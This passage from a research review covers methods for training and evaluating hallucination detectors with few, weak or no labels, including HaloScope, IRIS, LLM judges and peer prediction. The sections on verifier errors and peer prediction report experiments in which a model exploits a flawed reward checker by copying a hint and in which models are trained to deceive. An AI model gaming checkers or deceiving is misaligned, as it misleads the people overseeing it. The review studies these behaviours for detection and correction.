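### Explanations as training data for detectors

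A direct test of the colouring idea would compare a detector trained on true statements alone with one trained on the same statements plus explanations. The closest experiments use explanations for other purposes, mostly to supplement labels.

*FaithLens* (2025) is a detector that checks claims against a source. Existing training sets supplied only verdicts, so its developers used a large reasoning model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Think, to generate data with explanations. They filtered this data and trained the detector on it, then used a second stage of training to reward correct verdicts and good explanations. Nobody had to write explanations by hand, but the reward for correct verdicts still depends on true/false labels.

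*Hallucination-aware Faithful Reasoning in Remote Sensing* (2026) reports that a detector classified more accurately, and produced more outputs that a program could read, after its training targets changed from short diagnoses to fuller ones. This is weak evidence that the explanations helped, because the detector trained on the fuller diagnoses after the short ones and so had more training by then. The paper acknowledges that this was not a controlled test, and it gives no confidence intervals. A final stage of reinforcement learning raised the share of readable outputs by another 41.5 percentage points and accuracy by 21 points, so some of the gain in accuracy may come from formatting.

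A detector can also use a model's reasoning without learning from explanations. *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection* (2025) introduces RACE, which samples several answers with their reasoning and measures, among other things, whether the lines of reasoning agree. This agreement was the most useful signal on its own. Adding the reasoning signals to detectors that compare only answers improved them on HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from more than one document. Methods that relied on the reasoning and ignored disagreement between the answers typically did worse. Comparing answers and reasoning would still not detect an error that the model repeats for the same reasons every time, such as a wrong year.

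## Can a detector learn from outputs nobody has labelled?

A deployed model produces many answers, which its developer can collect at almost no cost. If the true answers differ from the false ones in a regular way, a detector might learn the difference without labels.

Du, Xiao and Li (2024), in *HaloScope*, describe such a collection as a mixture. With π again standing for the base rate of true statements, the mixture is:

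all outputs = π × true outputs + (1 − π) × hallucinations

Suppose π, the share of outputs that are true, is 0.7, and a feature appears in 10 per cent of true outputs and 80 per cent of hallucinations. It then appears in 31 per cent of all outputs. A developer without labels can measure the 31 per cent but not the other three numbers.

### Why the mixture does not sort itself

Many combinations of rates would make a feature appear in 31 per cent of unlabelled outputs. If 70 per cent of the outputs are true, the feature could appear in 10 per cent of the true outputs and 80 per cent of the hallucinations. If only 30 per cent are true, those two rates could be swapped. Knowing that 70 per cent are true rules out the swap, but the feature could still appear in 31 per cent of both kinds and be useless. It could also appear in 40 per cent of the true outputs and 10 per cent of the hallucinations,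 so the developer can't tell whether the feature is a sign of truth or of hallucination.

Unlabelled outputs do not help a detector in the limit. In the game of Karbasi and colleagues, the detector can already check whether the model can output any given statement, so seeing a stream of outputs adds no information. If a model outputs exactly the statements in one candidate set, L, and another candidate, M, lacks at least one of them, then the model hallucinates if M is the real set but not if L is. Its outputs are the same in both cases. It follows from the rules of the game that, without correct examples or labels, every detector fails on every list of at least two candidates.

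A detector that learns from unlabelled outputs therefore needs an assumption or some information from elsewhere.

### Known truths and a base rate

One solution is to add a set of statements known to be true. Statisticians call this learning from positive and unlabelled data, with "true" as the positive class. Running the detector on the known truths shows how often it flags true statements, and the base rate then determines how often it flags false ones.

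Let F₁ be the share of known truths that the detector flags, and F₂ the share of unlabelled outputs. False alarms make up πF₁ of all outputs. The rest of the flagged outputs, F₂ − πF₁, are hallucinations that the detector caught, and hallucinations make up 1 − π of all outputs. The error rate is therefore

risk = πF₁ + [(1 − π) − (F₂ − πF₁)]

In the example, the detector flags 10 per cent of the known truths and 31 per cent of the unlabelled outputs. We can calculate its risk from these rates without labelling any statement false. False alarms contribute 0.07 and missed hallucinations contribute 0.30 − 0.24 = 0.06, so the risk is 0.13.

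The estimate depends heavily on the base rate. If the developer assumes that 75 per cent of outputs are true instead of 70, the estimated risk falls from 0.13 to 0.09. The data give only an upper limit on the base rate. The detector passes 69 per cent of all outputs and 90 per cent of the known truths, so at most 69/90, or 77 per cent, of the outputs can be true. This limit equals the real base rate only if the detector passes no hallucinations.

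Karbasi and colleagues ask whether a model hallucinates. Anyone who knows that the base rate of true outputs is below 100 per cent already knows that it does, but still has to find out which outputs are false.

The known truths also have to resemble the model's own true outputs. Encyclopaedia sentences are easy to collect, but a detector trained on them may learn to recognise encyclopaedia prose. Du and colleagues found signs of this problem when they trained an older method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), once on human-written answers and once on model outputs. Training on model outputs gave better results in seven of eight tests. If both conditions hold, the sampling error of the estimate for a fixed detector shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, as with random comparisons.

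### Two pools with different base rates

A developer may instead have two unlabelled pools, such as answers to easy questions and answers to hard ones. If the developer knows the base rates of both pools, they can calculate the error rate with the same subtraction used earlier for pools made by comparisons.

A detector can learn to rank outputs by their chance of being false without knowing the base rates. Suppose there are two pools of outputs, one 80 per cent true and the other 50 per cent true, and that true statements look the same in one pool as in the other, as do false ones. The more an output looks like the second pool, the more likely it is to be false. A classifier that learns to tell the pools apart therefore produces this ranking, though it doesn't show where to put the cut-off.

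The signal is weak, because even a perfect truth detector would separate these pools with an AUROC of only 0.65. Easy and hard questions usually also differ in topic and length, and a classifier would probably learn those differences first.

### HaloScope and the shape of the hidden states

HaloScope uses an assumption about the model's hidden states in place of known truths. Du and colleagues assume that most outputs are true and that hallucinations lie farther from the centre of the data. The method has four steps:

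1. Feed each question and answer through the model and record the hidden state at the last word, taken from one of the model's successive layers of computation.
2. Subtract the average of all these states, and find the few directions along which they spread most.
3. Score each output by how far it lies from the centre along those directions, using squared distances. Outputs above a threshold get the provisional label "hallucination" and the rest get "true".
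4. Train a small neural network on the provisional labels.

A simple case shows why true outputs must be the majority. Suppose every true output sits at 0 on a line and every hallucination at 1. If 30 per cent are hallucinations, the average is 0.3. The squared distance is then 0.09 for true outputs and 0.49 for hallucinations, so the method labels every output correctly. If 70 per cent are hallucinations, the average is 0.7, the distances swap, and every label is wrong.

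Du and colleagues tested the method on four sets of questions, including TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. Its AUROC for LLaMA-2-7B outputs was 0.786 on TruthfulQA, 0.774 on TriviaQA, 0.764 on CoQA and 0.940 on TyDiQA-GP. A classifier trained on fully labelled TruthfulQA outputs reached 0.810.

The method still uses some labels, because Du and colleagues chose the layer, the number of directions and the threshold with a validation set of 100 labelled questions. TruthfulQA has only 817 questions, and a quarter were used for testing, so the classifier trained on full labels had only about five times as many. The labels for both tuning and testing came from an automatic comparison with reference answers, so errors in that comparison affect the scores.

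HaloScope has no theoretical guarantee. Du's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning*, analyses when a related method can pick out unfamiliar images from unlabelled data, but its chapter on HaloScope has no such analysis. A guarantee would have to assume that the widest spread in the hidden states is related to truth, but it could equally come from topic or length.

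### A few labels spread over many outputs

In *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection* (Park, Du and colleagues, 2025), the Truthfulness Separator Vector starts from a small number of labelled answers, 32 for TruthfulQA and 64 for each of three other question sets.

The method learns a single list of about 4,000 numbers and adds it to the model's hidden states at a middle layer when the model is run again on a finished answer. The model's weights stay the same. Training adjusts these numbers until the final hidden states of true and false answers form two separate clusters, each with a typical point at its centre.

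The method then gives each unlabelled answer a provisional label based on how close it lies to each centre. It does this with optimal transport, which finds the best overall match subject to quotas. If 60 per cent of the labelled answers are true, 60 per cent of the provisional labels must also be "true". The method then adds the 128 answers with the most certain labels to the training set and trains again.

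The quotas rely on the labelled answers to estimate the base rate, which is reasonable only if those answers are a random sample. Even then, 32 labels give a rough estimate. If the real base rate is 70 per cent, the share in the sample could easily fall between 54 and 86 per cent.

Most of the performance comes from the labelled answers. With Llama-3.1-8B on TruthfulQA, the AUROC was 0.809 after training on the 32 labelled answers alone and 0.842 after adding the unlabelled ones. On the other three datasets, the unlabelled answers raised the AUROC by 0.032 to 0.049. Without the added vector, the same training gave an AUROC of about 0.52, close to guessing.

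Using more unlabelled answers does not always help. On TruthfulQA, 95.3 per cent of the provisional labels were right with 128 answers, but only 81.8 per cent were right with the largest number that Park and colleagues tried. On TriviaQA, detection was best with 128 answers and worsened with more. The method has no bound on its error rate and no guarantee that the provisional labels are right.

### The model's own verdict as a label

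*Unsupervised Hallucination Detection by Inspecting Reasoning Processes* (Srey, Wu and Luu, 2025) introduces IRIS, a method that trains a detector on labels from the language model itself. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct checked each statement step by step and gave the probability that it was correct. That probability was the provisional label, so a statement could count as 0.9 true. A small network then learned to predict these labels from the model's hidden states during the check. To limit the effect of wrong labels, the training mixed each label with the network's current prediction.

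Srey and colleagues contrast this with MIND, which cuts off Wikipedia articles, has a model continue them, and labels each continuation by whether its names match those in the original. In their example, a model continues an article with the true statement that Marie Curie was the first woman to win the Davy Medal. MIND labels the statement a hallucination because the original sentence contains a different name.

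CCS instead uses consistency, training a detector so that its probabilities for a statement and its negation add up to one. As with unordered pairs, a detector that reverses every verdict meets this condition equally well. So does one that tracks any other property that always differs between a statement and its negation. In the tests by Srey and colleagues, CCS was right on 57 to 63 per cent of statements on average, depending on the collection.

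IRIS did better than both. The table compares the three main methods with versions that had all the training labels. The first five rows give AUROC and the last three give the share of statements judged correctly, so the two groups are not comparable.

| Method and data | True/false labels used | Score | Score with all training labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaloScope, TruthfulQA | 100 for tuning | 0.786 | 0.810 |
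| Separator vector, TruthfulQA | 32, plus 100 for tuning | 0.842 | 0.855 |
| Separator vector, TriviaQA | 64, plus 100 for tuning | 0.840 | 0.872 |
| Separator vector, SciQ | 64, plus 100 for tuning | 0.858 | 0.886 |
| Separator vector, NQ Open | 64, plus 100 for tuning | 0.761 | 0.780 |
| IRIS, True-False | None in training | 90.4% | 91.3% |
| IRIS, HaluEval2 | None in training | 70.6% | 76.7% |
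| IRIS, HELM | None in training | 68.4% | 77.8% |

True-False consists mostly of simple factual statements, such as ones about animals and cities. HaluEval2 contains ChatGPT's answers to difficult questions, and HELM contains continuations of Wikipedia articles by six models. IRIS nearly matches full labelling on the simple statements but falls more than nine percentage points short of it on the Wikipedia continuations.

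A detector trained on the model's verdicts can be more accurate than the verdicts themselves. IRIS, using a model of only 500 million parameters, was 12 percentage points more accurate on True-False than the model's stated confidence. Random mistakes in the verdicts largely cancel out in training, but the detector learns any mistakes that follow a pattern. IRIS is therefore not guaranteed to work unless someone can show that the model's mistakes are random.

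### How the methods fare in later comparisons

In the 2026 OpenHalDet tests, Li and colleagues found that HaloScope did much worse than its original results suggested. On question answering with four recent models, its AUROC was between 0.57 and 0.61, while SAPLMA, which needs labels, scored between 0.74 and 0.81. Even perplexity, which needs no training and measures how improbable an answer's words are under the model's own probabilities, scored between 0.67 and 0.76. Across all tasks, including code and summaries, HaloScope scored between about 0.51 and 0.70.

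Other ways of making labels automatically did better in the same tests. MIND, which Li and colleagues describe as unsupervised, scored between 0.75 and 0.78 on question answering. SEP, which predicts from a single answer how much several answers to the same question would differ in meaning, scored between 0.65 and 0.81 depending on the model. But when Srey and colleagues trained MIND on Wikipedia continuations and tested it on other material, it was right on only 51 to 54 per cent of statements on average, compared with about 70 per cent on its own Wikipedia data. It may have learned little from its provisional labels that applied beyond Wikipedia.

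*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) compared several of these methods with logistic regression, one of the simplest trainable classifiers, across three models and three datasets. With every example labelled, logistic regression on the hidden states had an average AUROC of 0.952, compared with 0.710 for the separator vector, 0.606 for HaloScope and 0.537 for CCS. None of the 12 more complicated designs that Lee and colleagues built improved on logistic regression.

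This comparison puts HaloScope and the separator vector at a disadvantage, because both were designed for answers that the model had written, and here the models read prepared true and false answers. Lee and colleagues do not dispute the two methods' published scores. The result shows that a simple classifier is enough when labels are plentiful, but it gives little evidence about how to detect hallucinations without labels.

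Lee and colleagues found that true and false answers differ mainly in their average hidden state. Removing the direction between the two averages reduced detection to chance, yet this direction accounted for less than 3 per cent of the total spread. HaloScope looks for the directions of widest spread, so it could easily miss this one, which helps to explain why it struggles.

The direction can also be found without any false labels, at least in theory. The average of all outputs lies on the line between the average true output and the average hallucination. Subtracting the average of a set of known truths from the average of the unlabelled outputs therefore gives the right direction, even if the proportion of hallucinations is unknown. If 90 per cent of outputs are true, this difference is only a tenth of the distance between the average true output and the average hallucination, so estimating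 the direction equally well takes roughly 100 times as much data. Lee and colleagues did not test this approach, but in their experiments the same direction, computed from labels, gave an AUROC of 0.834 on its own.

Moving a detector to new material is a problem for all these methods, but the results vary:

- HaloScope reached 0.763 on TruthfulQA with directions taken from TriviaQA, compared with 0.786 with its own. It still trained its classifier on TruthfulQA outputs.
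- The separator vector reached 0.798 on TriviaQA after training on TruthfulQA, compared with 0.840 after training on TriviaQA.
- IRIS lost 3.1 percentage points on average when Srey and colleagues tested it on different topics and collections.
- Lee and colleagues found that the directions separating true from false answers were almost unrelated between their three datasets.

In a small test with TruthfulQA, Lee and colleagues also applied the direction learned from prepared answers to answers the model had written itself. The AUROC was 0.477, no better than guessing, although a classifier trained and tested on the prepared answers reached 0.943. The detectors in the first two tests may have transferred better because the question sets in those tests had similar formats.

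### Errors the model makes confidently

All these methods have trouble with errors that a model makes consistently and confidently. Suppose a model has wrongly learned that Curie won the chemistry prize in 1921 and treats this just as it treats correct facts. If asked to check the date, it reports high confidence, so IRIS labels the statement true. If the hidden state also resembles those of true statements, HaloScope places the statement near the centre and the separator vector method places it in the true cluster. The separator vector method may also add the statement to its training set, because it selects the answers whose labels seem most certain.

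If a model wrongly answers a question with the year 1921, collecting more of its outputs does not help a detector find the error, because the same model would produce the same outputs, stated confidence and hidden states if 1921 were correct. Only information from outside the model, such as a label or a reference text, can show whether the year is correct.

The studies do not count such errors separately, but their scores give some indirect evidence of how common they are. SelfCheckGPT flags an answer when other answers to the same question contradict it, so it should do badly where a model repeats its mistakes. With LLaMA-2-7B, its AUROC was 0.732 on TriviaQA but only 0.530 on TruthfulQA, where the questions invite common misconceptions. Park and colleagues found a similar gap with Llama-3.1-8B (0.802 and 0.570), but almost none with Qwen-2.5-7B (0.623 and 0.617). Repeated errors would explain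 the low scores on TruthfulQA, although mistakes in the automatic labels could also have contributed.

How well IRIS works depends on what the model knows. The fully labelled version uses the same hidden states, so the gap between the two shows how much accuracy is lost by relying on the model's own verdicts. On HaluEval2's open-domain questions, both versions were right on 93.2 per cent of answers. On biomedical questions, accuracy was 59.6 per cent with the model's verdicts and 72.9 per cent with correct labels. On Wikipedia continuations by the chat version of LLaMA-2-7B, the corresponding figures were 66 and 85 per cent. In the last two cases, the hidden states contained information about truth that the model's stated confidence did not reflect, and the network found it only when trained on correct labels.

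The most direct count of labelling errors comes from the separator vector's provisional labels. Of the 128 answers whose labels seemed most certain, about 6 were mislabelled on TruthfulQA and about 14 on TriviaQA. These errors include true answers labelled false as well as false ones labelled true. Park and colleagues could count them only because they had labels for the answers that the method treats as unlabelled.

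## What can be guaranteed when the judges themselves make mistakes?

Besides a model's own verdicts, developers can use labels from an outside source, such as a matching rule, a program that runs tests, or a second language model. These weak labels take little enough effort to produce that they can cover every output, but some are wrong. Developers often label both the training data and the test data with the same source, which hides any mistakes the detector has learned from it.

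### Detectors trained and tested on weak labels

In *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations*, Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) had LLaMA-2-7B answer questions about short passages, some of which did not contain the answer. They counted an answer as a hallucination if the passage did not support it. One set of labels came from a rule that accepted an answer if it contained a reference answer or closely resembled one in meaning, or if the model rightly declined to answer. The other set came from Mistral-7B-Instruct, which judged the answer given the passage and the question. They trained detectors on the hidden states of 10,500 answers, using Mistral's verdicts as labels. On 5,000 other answers, the best detector had an AUROC of 0.858 and an accuracy of 80.4 per cent.

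Nobody checked the labels by hand, so these scores measure how well a detector predicts Mistral's verdicts. The two sets of labels may also differ greatly. Similarity to the reference answer, which the rule relies on, had an AUROC of 0.41 on the same test, worse than guessing. Questions without a reference answer may explain part of this, but only human labels could show which source is more often right.

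*Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals* (Fonseca, Rodrigues and Romano, 2026) studies models that send each piece of text through a few of their many sub-networks, called experts. Its detector, InnerExpert, uses signals such as how evenly the model spreads its choices among experts and how much the chosen experts' outputs differ. Another language model, GLM-5.1, compared each answer with reference evidence and marked the hallucinated words. The training questions dated from 2024 and 2025, and the test used 365 questions from the first half of 2026 plus 200 from each of four other collections. For judging whole answers, the best version averaged an AUROC of 0.912 on Gemma-4-26B and 0.882 on the smaller OLMoE-1B-7B. For judging single words or parts of words, the best averages were 0.753 and 0.762, respectively.

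These scores again measure agreement with the judge. Fonseca and colleagues compared GLM-5.1's labels with human ones, but they describe this check as small, and another of their results is a reason to want a larger one. On OLMoE's answers to one collection, NQ-Open, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.051. Reversing that score would give 0.949, better than the 0.926 of the InnerExpert version that was best on average. The answers GLM-5.1 marked as hallucinated were therefore nearly always more predictable to OLMoE than the answers GLM-5.1 accepted. Longer answers might be both more predictable and more likely to contain an error, or GLM-5.1 might wrongly reject them too often. The AUROC can't distinguish these explanations.

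### Errors that cancel out and errors that do not

How much harm wrong labels do depends on which labels are wrong. Suppose a detector can distinguish ten kinds of statement, each kind is either all true or all false, and there are 100 labelled statements of each. A judge mislabels 100 of the 1,000 statements. If the errors are random, about 90 labels of each kind are right, and a detector that follows the majority label classifies all ten kinds correctly. If all 100 errors fall on one kind, such as true statements with more detail than the reference answer, the detector learns to reject every statement of that kind.

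When both detectors are tested on labels from the same judge, the flawed one ranks above the perfect one. The perfect detector scores 90 per cent because it disagrees with every wrong label, and the flawed one scores 100 per cent because it matches every label, including the wrong ones.

More generally, suppose a judge flags a share c of hallucinations and a share f of true statements, regardless of what the statements are about. The judge then flags a statement that has a chance p of being false with probability f + (c − f)p. If c is larger than f, this probability rises with p, so a detector trained on enough of these labels still ranks statements correctly, and only the cut-off changes. For example, if c is 0.8 and f is 0.1, the judge flags a statement with an even chance of being false 45 per cent of the time, so the cut-off should be 0.45 instead of 0.5. When the judge's errors depend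 on the statement, no single adjustment repairs the ranking.

Chen and colleagues measured how labelling errors distort a detector's measured accuracy. On their collection of answers based on retrieved documents, only 74.9 per cent of a language-model judge's labels were correct. They tested a detector that used the judge's prompt with three examples added. Its accuracy was 93.0 per cent when scored against the judge's labels, but 73.8 per cent when scored against human-verified labels.

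Random errors instead lowered the detector's measured accuracy, and by a predictable amount. Flipping 15 per cent of the human-verified labels at random reduced it to 65.6 per cent. This is close to the expected 66.7 per cent, since the detector should match 85 per cent of the labels it previously got right and 15 per cent of those it got wrong. A developer who knows the flip rate can reverse this calculation to estimate accuracy on the original labels, but cannot tell from the 93.0 per cent figure alone that it is 19 points too high.

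Chen and colleagues list among their main findings that errors that depend on the statement do more harm than random ones, but their training experiments do not establish this. A fine-tuned detector had an F1 of 0.663 when trained on clean labels, 0.631 with random errors, and 0.632 to 0.643 with three kinds of statement-dependent error. Its accuracy fell by about 3 to 4 points with the statement-dependent errors and not at all with the random ones, but they report no significant difference overall.

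### Working back from known error rates

Suppose a judge catches 80 per cent of hallucinations, wrongly flags 10 per cent of true statements, and flags 20 per cent of a model's outputs. If h is the real share of hallucinations, then

0.8h + 0.1(1 − h) = 0.2

so h is 0.1/0.7, or 14.3 per cent. The general formula is

h = (share flagged − f) / (c − f)

Out of 1,000 outputs, the judge flags about 114 hallucinations and 86 true statements, and misses 29 hallucinations. The correction gives these totals, but it doesn't show which of the 200 flagged statements are true.

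Without the two error rates, "the judge flagged 20 per cent" says little about the real share of hallucinations:

| Hallucinations caught | True statements wrongly flagged | Real share of hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5% | 20.0% |
| 80% | 10% | 14.3% |
| 80% | 15% | 7.7% |
| 80% | 20% | 0% |
| 60% | 10% | 20.0% |
| 100% | 10% | 11.1% |

A judge's error rates measured in one setting may not apply in another. In the audit by Valjakka and colleagues, telling GPT-5-mini to look for support instead of falsehoods raised the share of true answers it wrongly flagged from 12 to 51 per cent. A new topic or model could also change a judge's error rates.

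Knowing the judge's error rates also makes it possible to correct a detector's test score. In the example, hallucinations make up 57 per cent of the statements the judge flags and 3.6 per cent of those it passes. Because these shares are known, the subtraction used for comparisons works for these two groups too. If a detector catches 70 per cent of hallucinations and flags 5 per cent of true statements, scoring it against the judge's labels makes it seem to catch only 42 per cent of hallucinations and to flag 7 per cent of true statements. The subtraction recovers the real rates, provided the detector and the judge make their mistakes independently. If they tend to make the same mistakes, the corrected score will be too high.

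### Two worlds with the same record

The judge's two error rates have to be estimated from something other than its own verdicts. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proved this kind of limit for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which developers train a language model to give answers that an automatic checker accepts. The paper's checker follows a fixed rule and never rejects a correct answer, but it may accept a wrong one.

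A checker that looks only at the last digit of a year accepts both 1911 and 1921 as the year Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Training with this checker would proceed identically in our world, where 1911 is correct, and in one where 1921 is correct, if it started from the same model and made the same random choices. At each step, the model would get the same question and give the same answer, the checker would return the same verdict, and training would change the model in the same way. The two worlds would therefore end with identical records of every answer, verdict, probability and internal weight.

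A monitor that uses only this record can't distinguish between these worlds, so it raises an alarm just as often when some accepted answers are wrong as when all of them are right. Its chance of detecting errors therefore equals its chance of a false alarm.

Knowing that some accepted answers are wrong does not show which ones. For any world, there is another in which every accepted answer has the opposite truth value. A monitor that labels 1921 as wrong is correct in one of these worlds and mistaken in the other, so its chance of error is at least 50 per cent in at least one of them. Automatic adjustments to training have the same problem, because making 1921 rarer removes errors in one world and correct answers in the other. No adjustment based on the record alone can therefore guarantee fewer errors without losing correct answers.

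This is the same reasoning as for a single wrong label in the game of Karbasi and colleagues. It also applies to a detector trained only on the checker's verdicts, although Moya and colleagues do not discuss that case. Collecting more verdicts from the same checker does not help.

The result rules out a guarantee that covers every possible world, but it does not show that every monitor fails. Someone who knows that Frederick Soddy won the 1921 prize can exclude the world in which Curie won it, and so could a second checker that looked at the third digit. Moya and colleagues also cite a 2025 method by Cai and colleagues that uses known error rates to correct training, but this requires assuming that the errors follow a particular pattern.

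Training can also make a checker's known error rates out of date. The checker gives correct answers and the errors it accepts the same reward, so the reward doesn't favour the correct ones. The simplest example that Moya and colleagues analyse has one correct answer, one accepted error and one rejected answer. Training then favours whichever accepted answer is already more common. If that is the error, the checker accepts more of the model's answers while the model falls further short of what it could have learned.

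### What audits restore

An audit reveals whether an accepted answer is really correct. Moya and colleagues use audits in a method called projected audit correction. It calculates which change to the model's weights would make the audited errors rarer, then removes the part of that change that would affect the overall acceptance rate. Because the acceptance rate stays the same, any probability the correction takes from wrong accepted answers goes to correct ones.

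The correction works only if it outweighs the pressure towards errors from the checker's rewards. The theorem also assumes that the audits cover every accepted error the model still has some chance of producing, and that the correction stays effective throughout training. If q(0) is the share of accepted answers that are wrong at the start, the share at time t is then at most

q(0)e^(−λκt) + (D / 4λκ)(1 − e^(−λκt))

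Here λ is the strength of the correction, κ is a lower limit on its effectiveness, and D is the greatest pressure towards errors. The first term shrinks towards zero over time, but the second remains if the pressure persists. For example, if D is 0.4 and λκ is 1, the bound settles at 10 per cent, and doubling λ halves it.

Auditing every answer would usually be too expensive, so a developer can audit answers at random and give more weight to errors that were less likely to be picked. This gives the right correction on average, but when audits are rare, a single correction can point in the wrong direction.

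The experiment used Qwen2-0.5B, a very small model, which had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules. The checker tested only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint in which those two digits were correct and the earlier ones wrong, so the model could pass by copying the hint. Moya and colleagues first trained the model on a mixture of 30 per cent correct answers, 30 per cent wrong answers that the checker accepted and 40 per cent answers that it rejected. They then ran 20 rounds of reinforcement learning.

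| Training | Correct answers on test prompts |
|---|---|
| Checker only | 2.2% |
| Checker, with every accepted answer audited | 97.2% |
| Checker, with a quarter of accepted answers audited | 95.2% |

Without audits, the checker accepted 99.4 per cent of the answers. If the model at first reproduced the mixture it had learned from, the checker accepted three in seven wrong answers at the start and more than 99 in 100 by the end. A developer who corrected the final figures using the checker's error rates from the start would have been badly misled.

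The results with partial auditing are encouraging because they go beyond what the theorem covers. But the checker had one simple flaw that the model exploited in one way, so each audited error was informative about most of the others. Factual errors are more varied, so an auditor who learns that Curie did not win in 1921 learns nothing about a wrong date for someone else. The audits also contained no mistakes. Even a quarter of all accepted answers is a lot for experts to check.

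### Estimating accuracy from agreement

With three or more judges, a developer may be able to estimate each one's accuracy without trusted labels. Suppose each judge is as accurate on true statements as on false ones, and the judges' errors are independent. Let x be twice a judge's accuracy minus 1, so x is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. For any two judges, twice their rate of agreement minus 1 equals the product of their x values.

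Say the first and second judges agree on 74 per cent of statements, the first and third on 66 per cent, and the second and third on 62 per cent. The three products are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives the square of the first judge's x:

0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64

The first judge's x is therefore 0.8 and its accuracy is 90 per cent. The same method gives 80 per cent for the second judge and 70 per cent for the third. Accuracies of 10, 20 and 30 per cent would produce the same rates of agreement, so the developer also has to assume that the judges do better than guessing. Two judges are not enough, because one rate of agreement can't determine two accuracies.

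In 1979, Alexander Dawid and Allan Skene published a more general method that estimates the true labels and each annotator's error rates together. Chen and colleagues used it to find and remove their least accurate annotators.

These estimates can be badly wrong, even ranking the most accurate judge last, when the judges' errors are not independent. Suppose two of the judges are copies of the same model and are right 80 per cent of the time, while the third is right 90 per cent of the time and its errors are independent of theirs. The copies always agree with each other, and each agrees with the third judge on 74 per cent of statements. The estimated accuracies are then 100 per cent for the copies and 74 per cent for the third judge.

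People's errors can overlap too. The individual annotators Chen and colleagues trained were about 77 per cent accurate, and when two of them agreed, they were right 89 per cent of the time. If their errors had been independent, that figure would have been at least 92 per cent. The gap is small, but one would expect it if some sentences mislead most readers.

### Rewarding answers that help predict other answers

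Peer prediction, a method for getting honest answers from a crowd, does not ask a judge what is true. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply it to language models. Several models, called participants, answer the same question. Another model, called the expert, estimates how probable one participant's answer is, first on its own and then after reading a second participant's answer. The second participant's score is

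log P(first answer, given the second) − log P(first answer)

averaged over the other answers and the experts. Suppose the expert gives "1911, for the discovery of radium and polonium" a probability of 0.2 on its own. If reading another participant's account of Curie's work raises this to 0.6, that participant scores log 3, or 1.10. If reading "1921" lowers it to 0.1, the score is −0.69. The expert doesn't need to know the date, only how one answer bears on another. The idea is that well-informed answers help to predict what others will write, including their mistakes.

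The basic theorem assumes that all participants and experts share the same prior, meaning the same beliefs about how likely each combination of answers is. Under this assumption, no participant can expect to gain by lying if everyone else is honest, and no other stable set of strategies gives anyone a higher reward. "Honest" here means that a participant reports what it believes, even if that belief is false.

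Qiu and colleagues also prove a version in which priors differ, as long as they come from the same population and do not differ without limit. Lying can then gain a participant at most ε, with probability 1 − δ, if the number of participants and the number of experts are each at least

(16B / ε) × log(B / ε + |A| / δ)

Here |A| is the number of possible answers, and B limits how strongly answers depend on each other and how much priors differ. With four possible answers, B = 2, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the theorem requires about 1,470 participants and the same number of experts. Smaller groups may work, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

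The main training experiment used four copies of Llama-3.1-8B as participants, one of them instructed to deceive, and SmolLM-135M, with 0.135 billion parameters, as the expert. Qiu and colleagues first trained an 8B model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the answer in each pair with the higher peer-prediction score. This restored most of the lost accuracy without true labels. It also worked better than training on direct verdicts from either the same small model or a judge with 7 billion parameters.

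Peer prediction became better at separating honest from deceptive participants as the participants grew larger relative to the expert, which Qiu and colleagues call inverse scaling. Direct judges did worse than guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the expert. This may be because a strong expert can predict the answers by itself, but a weak one has to rely on what it reads, so a misleading answer harms its predictions more and gets a lower score. The pattern also appeared with the model that Wen and colleagues had trained on human approval, which gave misleading answers without being instructed to deceive.

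The pattern has exceptions. In direct contests between an honest and a deceptive copy of the same model, the honest copy scored higher on 44 to 81 per cent of questions, depending on the models. The 81 per cent figure came from an expert larger than the participants.

A hallucination detector also has to find honest mistakes, and here the results are less favourable. This table gives the correlation between each method's scores and whether the answers were correct:

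| Parameters of the expert or judge | 0.135B | 0.36B | 0.5B | 1B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer prediction | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.05 | −0.04 | −0.16 |
| Direct verdicts | 0.04 | −0.01 | −0.02 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.24 |

Peer prediction was better with small models, but a direct judge with 7 billion parameters did better than peer prediction with any expert. Correlations with a yes/no outcome tend to be low, so the comparison between the methods matters more than the size of the correlations.

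How well the scores track accuracy also depends on the subject. Qiu and colleagues found that the correlation between average score and average accuracy across topics was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Biographies fall under the subjects where the method did worst. Like scores from comparisons, these scores only rank answers and do not supply a cut-off.

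### When the judges share an error

If most participants have mistakenly learned that Curie won the chemistry prize in 1921, peer prediction rewards the answer "1921" because it helps predict what the others will write. Nobody is lying, so the theorem about honesty still holds. Agreement models fail here too, because they treat the shared mistake as evidence that the judges are accurate.

Qiu and colleagues ran a similar test, increasing the number of deceptive participants. With four participants and a 7B expert, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones once two participants were deceptive. With a 0.36B expert, honest answers still scored higher when two were deceptive, but results were mixed when three were. The theorems cover only participants who lie on their own, not groups that lie together.

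Suppose three judges are each wrong on 20 per cent of statements. If their errors are independent, the majority vote is wrong on 10.4 per cent. If all three are wrong on the same statements, the majority vote is still wrong on 20 per cent, and adding more judges that make the same errors does not help.

Using trusted labels only where judges disagree misses the errors that all the judges share. Salehmohamed and colleagues suggest having people check cases of disagreement, and in the first round of annotation by Chen and colleagues, a sentence went to more annotators only if the first two disagreed. With the three judges above, 1.5 per cent of unanimous verdicts are wrong if the errors are independent, and 20 per cent if the errors are fully shared. Auditing a random sample of unanimous verdicts can therefore show how reliable the judges' agreement is.

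## How many true/false labels does a guaranteed error rate need?

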